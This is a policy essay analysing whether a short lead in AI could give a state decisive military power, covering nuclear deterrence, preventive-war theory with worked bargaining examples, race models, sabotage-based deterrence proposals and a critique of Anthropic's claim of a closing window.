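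In a pitch deck quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Rivals have kept up so far. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview's cyber ability within weeks, and Chinese open-weight models have stayed only months behind the frontier. The prediction could still come true in a later cycle.

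### Weapons take longer than software

Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories making billions of drones, and thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. The US Army is acquiring about 50,000 drones. A billion is 20,000 times as many, or slightly more than 14 doublings, so reaching it would take about seven years even if output doubled every six months.

He also thinks economic growth could reach tens of percent a year. At 30% a year, an economy grows by about 17% in seven months, which is useful but far from decisive. A country would need to stay ahead for years to gain an overwhelming advantage in production. The United States would also start behind China in drone production.

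Cyber operations avoid this delay because they need no new factories, so they are the most plausible way to turn a lead of months into military power. However, the American tests of Mythos suggest that breaking into well-protected networks may also take months.

### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that a short lead probably could not become decisive. A state that can still destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones are. North Korea has a tiny economy and far fewer warheads than the United States, yet the United States can neither safely invade it nor force it to give up its weapons. To overcome this kind of deterrent, a state with AGI would need either a first strike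 that reliably disarmed its enemy or a near-perfect defence.

A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Fearon therefore doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could also deploy decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its command computers from outside networks. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that missile submarines could patrol Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters.

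He thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys can multiply the objects a defender has to track. Even if missile defence became perfect, a state could still smuggle small bombs into enemy cities or send them by sea. Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, appears to be partly a response to American missile defences.

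Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. He also accepts that a cyberattack might temporarily disable nuclear command systems, though the attacker would then have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered. His conclusion applies to states that have prepared their forces well, so it depends heavily on whether they prepare in time.

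Generous and colleagues, who are affiliated with the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, doubt that a short lead in AI would give the United States a decisive advantage. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take ten years. But AI has already brought some scientific advances decades early. Generous and colleagues calculate that, at the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, predictions of the most complex protein structures would not have reached the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s.

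They recommend preparing many different ways to retaliate, so that no single breakthrough could defeat them all. Their laboratory would probably benefit from such a programme, but the construction schedule is strong evidence that major changes take a long time. Some of Fearon's countermeasures, such as using decoys and keeping bombers in the air, would be much faster than building a new submarine. The attacker would also face delays if its plan required new sensors or millions of drones.

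Better detection is another possible route to a disarming strike. Aschenbrenner expects improved sensors to find mobile launchers and even the quietest submarines. He also expects tiny drones to sabotage nuclear forces from inside the defender's country. Fearon cites the researcher Edward Geist, who argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine the data from so many sensors when the defender uses decoys and deception. A disarming strike would also require tracking all the submarines until the moment of attack, which is much harder than finding one.

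An attack on command networks would need less hardware. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* suggests that superhuman hacking might neutralise nuclear deterrents. Two researchers Luisa Rodriguez interviewed for the 80,000 Hours podcast consider this the most plausible route, because even deep bunkers depend on digital links to the weapons. But they think an attacker would find it extremely hard to be nearly certain of success, and that even a 95% effective first strike would be a huge gamble. They accept that very fast AI progress could leave a rival too little time to adapt.

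However, the attacker may not need a perfect strike. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines success as destroying enough weapons to avoid unacceptable damage. A missile defence could then intercept warheads that survive the strike. Suppose the enemy has 400 warheads, a strike destroys 95% of them and a defence stops 90% of the rest. On average, 20 warheads survive the strike and two get through. If the strike and the defence were each 99% effective, the chance of even one warhead getting through would be about 4%.

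Fearon's case is therefore weaker against a combination of good systems than against either alone. But the attacker would have to trust both percentages without a realistic test, and a single hidden flaw could make both wrong. The defender could also respond with weapons that neither system was designed to stop. The evidence favours Fearon if rivals have years to adapt. If they have only months, the outcome is much less certain, especially if the attacker can disable command networks.

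AI could still decide a smaller war. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, and that a one-sided cyber advantage could greatly help conventional operations for a short time. He guesses that AI will favour defenders once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground. Winning a war over Taiwan would change the balance of power but would not give China control over the United States.

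### How likely is the whole chain?

Each part of the argument has to hold, so the overall probability is lower than that of any single part. Davidson puts the chance of a software explosion at 10 to 40%. Suppose there is then a 50% chance that the leader protects its lead, a 50% chance that it builds the necessary weapons or cyber tools in time, and a 50% chance that those weapons or tools overcome nuclear retaliation. The chance of a decisive outcome by this route would be 1 to 5%.

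The three 50% figures are invented, and the steps aren't independent. An explosion much faster than Davidson's threshold would make all the later steps more likely and so raise the overall chance. The calculation is useful mainly because it separates disagreements about one step from disagreements about another. Someone who thinks the overall chance is 50% must expect both an explosion and success at nearly every later step.

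### Forecasts without a single winner

Colin Kahl of Stanford University expects the United States and China to lead in different areas. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he calls this "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". American companies would keep the best models and most of the compute. Chinese companies would spread slightly weaker but cheaper AI around the world and build it into factories, vehicles and other machines. He thinks Washington's decision to sell H200 chips to China makes this outcome more likely.

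*Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, an earlier article by Kahl and Mitre, identifies at least five separate races, including one to integrate AI into national security organisations. The technology analyst Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, likewise sees "no race with a clear end point". These forecasts fit the present distribution of capability well. They would be wrong if AI research accelerated so much that a lead in models soon brought a lead in everything else.

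*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) forecasts instead that competitors will keep eroding every lead, because of cheaper computing, open publication, leaks and researchers who change jobs. It reports that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022. At that rate, a country with one-seventh of the leader's compute, roughly China's position, would need about 20 months to match the leader's current models through efficiency alone, if both devoted the same share of their compute to training. Chinese models have usually trailed by much less, so the other causes probably matter too.

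Abiri's most striking evidence is that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one in Arena ratings fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. By early 2026 it had risen to 2.7%. He concludes that states should not give up safety rules for a temporary lead. His evidence is strong for AI development so far, but it comes from years when people did most of the research, so it can't rule out a change once AI does most of it.

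### What would change the odds

| Observation | Confidence in a decisive outcome |
|---|---|
| The doubling time stays below three months for a year without a matching jump in compute | Rises |
| One developer's lead over its American competitors grows through several releases | Rises |
| AI breaks into isolated military networks in realistic exercises | Rises |
| A state continuously tracks all of a rival's missile submarines for months | Rises sharply |
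| AI does most of the research at leading laboratories, but the doubling time stays near six months | Falls sharply |
| Followers keep matching frontier models within months | Falls |
| A rival steals a frontier model and runs it at scale | Falls |
| Nuclear states add decoys, isolated command links and new ways to deliver warheads | Falls |

Governments would try to hide some of this evidence, particularly successful thefts and advances in submarine tracking. Companies could also keep their fastest systems private, so outsiders might see an acceleration only months after it began. The earliest public warning would probably come from comparing American companies. They can buy similar chips and hire from the same pool of researchers, so if one began to pull ahead, a likely explanation would be that its research had sped up.

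## When a closing window pushes states to attack or race

A lead in AI could cause a war even if the lead would never have become decisive, because governments act on what they expect. A state that expects to be much weaker in a few years may decide to fight while it still can. It may also rush its own AI programme and accept dangers it would otherwise avoid. Political scientists explained the logic of these decisions long before modern AI, mostly by studying armies, railways and nuclear weapons.

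### Why a promise is not enough

Van Evera argues in *Military Power and the Causes of War* that war becomes more likely the more the relative power of states fluctuates. A declining state is more willing to fight because it has a window of opportunity now and expects a window of vulnerability later. It also negotiates in a hurry, before its position gets worse, which leaves less time to reach an agreement or warn an opponent. Rising states can be dangerous too, because they may demand the status and influence they think their new strength deserves.

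A preventive attack is one a state makes to stop an expected loss of relative power. Levy, in *Preventive War*, distinguishes it from a pre-emptive attack, which responds to an attack that seems imminent. Leaders who pre-empt do not want a war but believe one is about to start, while leaders who attack preventively want one because they expect to be worse off if they wait.

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some peaceful deal that both prefer. But if a rising state promises to go on treating its neighbour as generously as it does today, nobody can make it keep that promise once it is stronger, and the neighbour knows this. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) finds the same mechanism behind preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power.

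James Fearon showed in 1995 that a declining state may attack even if it expects no later war, because a stronger rival could dictate worse terms of peace. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) cites this result but finds that fear of a later war can also be a rational motive when new weapons may reach either side. Fearon doubts that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence.

### A worked example

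Suppose two states dispute something whose total value, now and in the future, is 1. The present accounts for 0.1 of that value and the future for 0.9. The future's weight, here 0.9, is higher for leaders who care more about the long run.

If the declining state fights now, it expects to win 0.7 of the stakes. It loses 0.1 to the war's destruction, so fighting is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

If it waits, the share it could win by fighting falls to 0.4. Its rival could then win 0.6, but war would cost the rival 0.1 as well, so fighting would be worth 0.5 to the rival. The rival will therefore insist on at least 0.5 in any later settlement, which leaves the declining state at most 0.5. That is the 0.4 it could win plus the 0.1 its rival saves by not fighting. Even if the rival gives up everything in the present, the declining state gets no more than:

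best peaceful outcome = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.55

This is less than 0.6, so the declining state fights. War leaves the rival with 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so both states would do better with a permanent split of 0.65 to 0.35, but the rival can't commit to it.

Now suppose the decline is uncertain and has probability q. If it doesn't happen, the rival would concede up to 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 in later settlements:

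best peaceful outcome = 0.1 + 0.9 × [q × 0.5 + (1 − q) × 0.8] = 0.82 − 0.27q

War is the better choice only if this is less than 0.6, so q must exceed about 0.81. A state that is 75% sure it will decline should still prefer the best available deal.

| Version of the example | Fighting pays if the chance of decline exceeds |
|---|---|
| Fall from 0.7 to 0.4 | 81% |
| Smaller fall, from 0.7 to 0.5 | Never pays |
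| Fall from 0.7 to 0.4, with a future weight of 0.7 | Never pays |
| Fall from 0.7 to 0 | 35% |
| Fall from 0.7 to 0, with a war cost of 0.3 for each side | 95% |

A state is more willing to fight when it fears a larger loss. A government that expects to lose everything to a rival's AI might fight over a chance of little more than one in three. States are less willing to fight when war would be more damaging, which is why nuclear weapons matter so much here. The thresholds assume the most generous deal the rival could accept. If the declining state expects only the bare minimum in every later negotiation, the first threshold drops from 81% to 15%.

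Levy's survey of the research supports most of these relationships and adds others. A state is more likely to attack if it expects the shift in power to be permanent, if it thinks its rival will exploit its new strength, and if it has no other remedy, such as finding allies or rearming. A fast shift leaves less time for those remedies. Levy also thinks a world with two leading powers is more dangerous than one with several, because a declining state has fewer potential allies. These factors make the competition between the United States and China look risky, except that both countries have nuclear weapons.

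How psychology affects the decision is less clear. Elected leaders face the political consequences of a war they start but can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors, so they may give the future less weight. But people tend to take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, which makes gambling on war more attractive to leaders who see only bad options.

The example assumes that a war settles the matter for good, which fits AI badly. A strike on an AI programme would more likely delay it than end it. Levy points out that a strike may not be worth the risk if the target can rebuild within a few years. In the first version of the example, the state loses 0.27 in all if its decline is certain. A strike that postponed the decline for a tenth of the future would prevent only 0.027 of that loss, so even a small retaliation could outweigh the gain.

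### Uncertainty can prevent a war or cause a mistaken one

Many earlier models of war assumed that states know how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead models states that have to estimate the shift from their own and their adversaries' past and present capabilities. The commitment problem can still cause war in this model, but less often, and the article finds support for this in data on power shifts and wars between states. It concludes that a sudden window of opportunity threatens peace less than earlier theories suggested.

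Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, show how uncertainty can cause unnecessary wars. They study shifts in power caused by a state's military investment. If an adversary can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and peace holds. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to finish the new capability before its adversary can react. The adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is investing.

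Such an attack can hit a state that was not arming. American leaders justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq largely by the danger of an Iraqi nuclear weapon, but inspectors later found no active nuclear programme. Some errors are unavoidable even with good intelligence. If a government attacked whenever it was 85% sure that a state was arming, and was right 85% of the time, about one in seven of its attacks would hit a state that was not.

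A satellite can photograph a large data centre and give a rough idea of its power supply, but it can't show how capable the models inside are. Rivals can therefore see a state's investment in AI fairly easily, but not the military result. This partial visibility is better for peace than complete secrecy, but a rival could still mistake an ordinary training run for a breakthrough, or miss a real one.

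According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, might make the pressure to attack especially strong. It might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they don't know how large or close the danger is.

### Stopping a monopoly or keeping one

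Most discussion of preventive attack is about a state that is losing the race and strikes the leader's laboratories. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in all of them. But they think a state is more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. Another version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that preventive attacks, which can be much smaller than wars, are also unlikely in all three scenarios.

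The bargaining example suggests one reason for this order. Suppose a state without AGI could win 0.5 in a war now, at a cost of 0.1, and would fall to 0.1 if its rival obtained AGI. With the same rival's cost and future weight as before, fighting is worthwhile only if the chance of the rival obtaining AGI exceeds 67%. Suppose instead that a state with a monopoly could win 0.9, at a cost of only 0.05 because it is so strong, and would fall to 0.5 if its rival caught up. The potential loss is again 0.4, but fighting is worthwhile once the chance of the rival catching up exceeds 42%. The monopolist would also know what its own AGI could do, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to guess what its rival's could do.

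Bas and Coe describe two historical monopolies with opposite results. In the early nineteenth century, European ships brought muskets to some Maori tribes in New Zealand before others. Tribes with muskets tried to destroy or enslave tribes without them, partly, Bas and Coe argue, to stop those tribes from getting muskets too. During its nuclear monopoly, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. President Truman did think about it, and wrote "drop one on Stalin" in a note to himself in June 1946.

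The two cases differ in how soon the monopolist expected to lose its advantage. The next ship could bring muskets to any tribe on the coast. American leaders expected the Soviet bomb years later than it came. Bas and Coe think this mistake helps explain American restraint, which other accounts attribute to moral doubts or military weakness.

An AGI monopoly might resemble the Maori case more than the American one in this respect. Rivals have matched each new AI model within months, so a monopolist would expect to lose its advantage soon. It would have a strong motive to attack and little reason to think that one attack would be enough. Unlike in the Maori case, however, its main rivals would have nuclear weapons, which is good reason to accept Burdette and Demelash's view that the overall risk is low. The risk would rise if leaders came to believe that AGI could disarm a nuclear power.

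### Racing instead of attacking

A state that fears falling behind can also speed up its own AI development, which takes fewer resources than war and is far more common. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a simple model to work out when two countries will do this even though both would be safer if neither did.

Each country chooses a normal or an accelerated pace, and one of them reaches AGI first. The first receives a benefit A and the second a benefit B. If only one country accelerates, the cautious one still has a chance x, below 50%, of coming first. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger, such as losing control of the AI or someone misusing it to make weapons. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's expected benefit by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c.

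With invented values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 0.3 for x, this gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table shows what one country can expect if the loss from the shared danger is smaller or larger than 16.

| Shared cost of danger | Neither accelerates | This country accelerates alone | Rival accelerates alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 |
| 20 | 60 | 56 | 24 | 40 |

When the cost is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and end up with 50 each, though they would have had 60 if both had stayed cautious. When the cost is 20, a country does best by doing whatever it believes its rival is doing. Caution and racing are then both stable, so the countries need some way to check on each other if they are to stay cautious.

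Restraint is also much harder to sustain when countries believe AGI is imminent. In a second version of the model, the countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any round. With the lower cost, accelerating against a cautious rival gains a country 16 − 10 = 6 when AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10% per round, caution is stable as long as it brings at least 0.67 more than acceleration in each round without AGI. If the chance is 50%, caution has to bring at least 6 more, nine times as much.

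The model assumes that both countries see the same risks and benefits, that AGI is certain to arrive, and that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. It also combines the benefit of inventing AGI with the benefit of using it. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second country might gain by learning from the first. If the second country's benefit rose from 20 to 60, the gain from accelerating would fall to 8, below the lower cost of 10, and the prisoner's dilemma would disappear. The case for racing is therefore weaker if armed forces take years to adopt AI and a follower can adopt it faster.

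*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised a fictional American president during a race to AGI. The participants first learned that China had started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support.

Participants who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which would have bypassed normal government procedures. They were also more open to measures that might destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were more willing to give up some American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Participants also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether any advantage would last.

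The exercise is good evidence that people who disagree about AGI will give a president very different advice, but weaker evidence that believing in a lasting advantage makes them more aggressive. RAND did not assign the beliefs at random, and people who already favoured a hard line on China may have been readier to believe in such an advantage. Participants also faced no real consequences for their advice.

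### Threatening sabotage to keep the peace

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the fear of preventive attack to keep any state from trying to dominate. They called the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under the proposal, as Mazarr explains in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, if a state sought a monopoly on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin by secretly degrading its training runs and go as far as physically damaging its data centres.

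The idea that a state can deter a rival's AI project by threatening to stop it has some support in theory. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the threat of preventive war deters a large military investment if the adversary can see that investment. A state that trusted its ability to stop a rival's project would also have less reason to panic about falling behind. Large data centres are fixed targets and hard to hide.

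Mazarr and other RAND researchers have criticised the proposal since it appeared, beginning with *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Their first objection is that the threat isn't credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious point at which to attack, because AI improves in many small steps. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. If a state reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked, it might be able to stop the attack.

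Their greatest fear is that the policy would make both sides nervous enough to strike by mistake. Each government would watch the other's laboratories for signs of a breakthrough, knowing that the other was ready to attack. Mazarr adds that MAIM gets the Cold War comparison backwards. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

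The objection about hundreds of targets is strongest if the aim is to cripple a whole national industry. Delaying one company's largest training run might require damage at only one or two sites. But other American companies are weeks or months behind the leader, so their work would soon make up for the loss. Secret sabotage is also hard to use as a deterrent, because it works best if the victim doesn't know who did it or even that it happened, but a threat deters only if the other side knows about it and believes it.

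Mutual sabotage might come about even if no government adopted it as a policy. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players who would both grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. In the model, powerful new weapons or the possibility of a first strike make the rivalry worse, while shared dangers, such as the spread of AI weapons to others, can make cooperation possible. The result depends on the payoffs Root assigns, so the model shows that rational states could end up sabotaging each other, but not that they are likely to.

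Mazarr proposes instead that both countries watch each other closely, keep investing, make their societies harder to harm and promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Dispersed and well-protected data centres would make a first strike less tempting. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also prefer resilience to either winning the race or slowing it. This approach reduces the gains from an attack without threatening anyone. However, Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, and accepts that a single dramatic threshold could change how governments behave.

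### What leaders believe and what they cannot see

Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that decision-makers' beliefs about AGI matter more for peace than how fast it is actually approaching. For a war to start, he argues, leaders would have to see a reason to attack and deterrence would have to fail. He thinks deterrence would usually hold against a large attack, because major wars obviously bring heavy losses and the American AI industry is too big and varied to destroy easily.

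Mueller is more worried about small attacks, such as a cyber intrusion, the sabotage of a power line or the assassination of a researcher. The attacker might expect to stay hidden, so a threat of retaliation would deter it less. Retaliating in kind also might not deter a state that was losing the race, because it could accept damage to both sides' programmes. Mueller therefore considers it very important to be able to identify who carried out an attack.

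China may not want to attack. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then steal or copy what it could and count on using the technology better. In that case, destroying an American data centre would destroy something China hoped to learn from.

Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, sees the greatest danger in the long period before AGI arrives, when each government has to guess what the other can do. Outsiders can count missiles, but much of the progress in AI is hidden in private code and data, so each side may assume the worst. Kreps concludes that fast, open development could be safer than slow, secretive development, partly because AGI itself might help governments predict how a crisis would unfold.

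The argument for openness is stronger than the argument for speed. Debs and Monteiro's work supports openness, since states can deter what they can see. But a faster shift in power gives a declining state less time to find allies or build up its own forces, and Levy expects faster shifts to make preventive war more likely. Miles Brundage, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that companies in a hurry neglect safety and security. Kreps's proposal would also require rivals to reveal more just when they had the most reason to hide a breakthrough.

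### The record of believed windows

Van Evera writes that windows are "common in perception, rare in reality". The claim is hard to test because nobody can know what would have happened if a state had waited. Still, several well-known windows turned out to be smaller than leaders thought, and acting on them usually went badly.

Before 1914, German military leaders were confident they could defeat Russia alone for years to come, but they feared they might not be able to beat Russia and France together by 1917, when Russia would have finished reforming its army and modernising its railways. According to Levy, they wanted a war to stop Russia's rise but insisted that Russia mobilise first, so that it would get the blame. The Russian programme was real, so the fear had some basis. It is unknown whether Russia and France would have used their new strength to attack Germany. Bismarck had earlier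 described preventive war as "suicide for fear of death", and Germany lost the war it chose to fight early.

American fears of a "missile gap" had much less basis. In the late 1950s, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, many Americans believed that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States, and John F. Kennedy made this an issue in the 1960 election. In September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for such missiles, fewer than the United States already had.

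Although the Soviet advantage did not exist, the American response to it gave Soviet leaders a real disadvantage to fear. Kennedy's government went on expanding the American missile force, and in October 1961 a senior Pentagon official publicly described American nuclear superiority. Van Evera argues that Soviet leaders then feared the United States would use this superiority to subjugate them, and that this fear led them to cause the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, so the missile gap was at most one cause among several.

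In the late 1970s, American critics of arms control warned of a "window of vulnerability". They calculated that accurate new Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy most American land-based missiles. The calculation was plausible, but those missiles were only part of the American force. Submarines carried about half of its nuclear warheads, and a presidential commission pointed out in 1983 that a Soviet planner would have to deal with submarines and bombers as well. The United States never made its land-based missiles safe from attack, and the Soviet Union never attacked them. The critics treated a weakness in one part of the force as a weakness in the whole, and people who equate a lead in AI models with a military lead make the same mistake.

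Sometimes a window really is closing. Germany was rearming quickly in the mid-1930s, and Britain and France could have resisted its move of troops into the Rhineland in 1936 at much lower risk than in 1939. Levy reports that Britain held back mainly because it expected Germany's advantage to be temporary. British leaders also doubted that a war would solve their security problems. A government that dismissed every warning about a closing window would sometimes make a serious mistake, so each one needs to be tested.

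Acting before a window closes can bring about the shift that a state feared. *Putin's Preventive War* argues that Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine fits the logic of preventive war. Russian leaders may have feared a stronger Ukraine with closer ties to the West, and the invasion produced one. Western governments sent Ukraine far more weapons than before, and Finland and Sweden joined NATO.

The same could happen with AI, even without new technology. When an American company urges its government to lock in a lead of one to two years, Chinese leaders can conclude from this that they will soon be permanently weaker. They might respond with a crash programme, more secrecy or more theft of American models. Americans could then take each of these as proof that the window was closing. In the bargaining example, a state prefers peace when it thinks it has a 50% chance of declining but prefers war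 if it comes to think the chance is 85%, even if nothing except its estimate has changed.

Mueller therefore advises the United States not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI. He admits that the government has little control over such exaggeration, because companies attract investment by making large claims. The newsletter Import AI concludes from RAND's research on preventive attack that policymakers need to understand powerful AI to prepare for it, but that convincing them it will change the world may also make them more willing to attack. For now, according to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage.

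## Testing a claimed deadline

A deadline claim combines a forecast of an event with a belief about what an action can achieve before it. An analyst should test the two separately, because the forecast may be sound even if the action would take too long, and the action may be worth taking whenever the event happens.

### Six questions

1. What event sets the deadline? People who disagree about everything else should be able to tell whether it has happened.
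2. How likely is the event in each year? One date isn't enough.
3. How long does the action take to work, counted from the decision to the effect?
4. What does each year of waiting cost?
5. What does the action cost if the forecast or the remedy turns out to be wrong?
6. Who gains if people believe the claim?

A claimed deadline is hardest to test when the event it refers to is vaguely defined. In the RAND exercises about a race to AGI, Predd and colleagues found that participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Two advisers can therefore disagree about urgency because they define AGI differently.

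How much a state loses by waiting depends on the kind of contest. Sam Roggeveen points out in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* that being first with the atomic bomb mattered enormously in the Second World War, but it is less clear how much coming second mattered in the Cold War.

### The last safe start

The latest date on which an action can begin and still finish in time is:

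last safe start = date of the event − time the action takes to work

Suppose, for illustration, that an action takes three years and must finish before an event that has a 10% chance of coming before 2028, a 50% chance before 2031 and a 90% chance before 2037. The action must start by 2025 to meet the early date, by 2028 to meet the middle date and by 2034 to meet the late date. Someone who looks only at the early date will conclude that it is already too late to start, while someone who looks only at the late date will conclude that there are years to spare.

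The table spreads the probability evenly between those dates and shows the chance of finishing before the event.

| Start of the action (January) | Finish | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2028 | 90% |
| 2027 | 2030 | 63% |
| 2028 | 2031 | 50% |
| 2029 | 2032 | 43% |
| 2034 | 2037 | 10% |

Waiting from 2027 to 2028 lowers the odds by 13 percentage points, and waiting another year lowers them by 7 more. The odds get worse every year, but they don't suddenly fall to zero in any year. Most real deadlines are probably like this, so it is more useful to ask how much a year's delay lowers the odds than whether it is too late.

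Making the action faster can help more than starting it earlier. If advance planning cut the action from three years to one, a start in 2027 would have a 90% chance of success instead of 63%. A ten-year action begun in 2027 would finish in 2037 and have only a 10% chance of being in time. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, which would fit a century of progress into the following decade. A navy worried about this would need remedies it could field much faster than a new class of submarine.

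### Anthropic's case for acting now

Anthropic's *2028* makes one of the fullest public arguments for a deadline in AI. It rests on five premises:

- Transformative AI will have arrived by 2028.
- The political systems that lead at that point will shape the rules for AI and gain military advantages that they can field within weeks.
- Compute is the most important input to better models, and democracies have much more of it than China.
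- Chinese companies stay close mainly by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models.
- If governments close those channels now, the United States may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, but the opportunity may not last.

Anthropic supports the premise about compute with production forecasts and statements from Chinese executives, one of whom called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions. Its evidence for the loopholes is a criminal case over $2.5 billion in diverted servers and a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. A former ByteDance researcher said that Chinese laboratories use distillation to avoid building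 their own data pipelines.

This is good evidence that the channels exist and that Chinese companies value them. It doesn't show how far behind those companies would fall without them.

A simple calculation gives the size of the slowdown Anthropic needs. Suppose Chinese developers begin 2027 six months behind, so that their best model equals an American one from July 2026. An American model released in July 2028 would then be 24 months of American progress ahead of it. For a 12-month lead, Chinese developers would have to reach that level in July 2029, making 24 months of progress in 30 months, or 80% of the American pace. For a 24-month lead, they would have to take 42 months, or 57% of the American pace. So far the lag has risen and fallen without a steady trend, which means they have roughly matched the American pace. A 12-month lead looks possible if controls are very effective, but a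 24-month lead would require a slowdown about twice as large.

The claim that the opportunity is closing has the least support. Anthropic gives a date for transformative AI but not for when tighter controls would stop being useful. Its main evidence of urgency is the speed of recent progress. With Mythos Preview, for example, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic says only that the window "will not necessarily remain open for long". Later accounts made the deadline sound firmer, as in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

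A year earlier, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a Washington think tank, had also described a closing window, but for a different reason. FAI's *The Closing Window to Win* (2025) warns that China will probably build a competitive chip industry at some point, though not within a year or two, and concludes that the United States should spread its AI products around the world first. Anthropic sees little evidence that China's chip industry will challenge America's. It expects AI progress to close the window instead, which implies a different date.

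### What the critics answer

Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who worked in China for decades, rejects the common belief in Washington that the first country to reach AGI wins. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI development has no finish line. Anthropic agrees, and warns that the word "race" wrongly implies one. Graylin and Anthropic disagree over whether a lead of a year or two would still be very valuable.

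Graylin's most direct objection is that controls haven't worked. He writes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its rules. His latest figure is at the low end of the estimates for 2026. The trend also can't show what the controls achieved, because the gap might have shrunk faster without them. Anthropic blames the loopholes for the narrowing, which is also consistent with the trend. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) go further and argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading at all.

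He is more persuasive about military use. Approving a model for secret American networks can take more than 12 months, and he cites reports that planners of the Iran campaign used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then 20 months old. A force that fields models 20 months late gains little from a 12-month lead unless its rival is just as slow. The delay is not fixed, because the Pentagon has since updated a product from an existing supplier within days. Still, the delay weakens the premise that whoever leads in models can field new capabilities within weeks.

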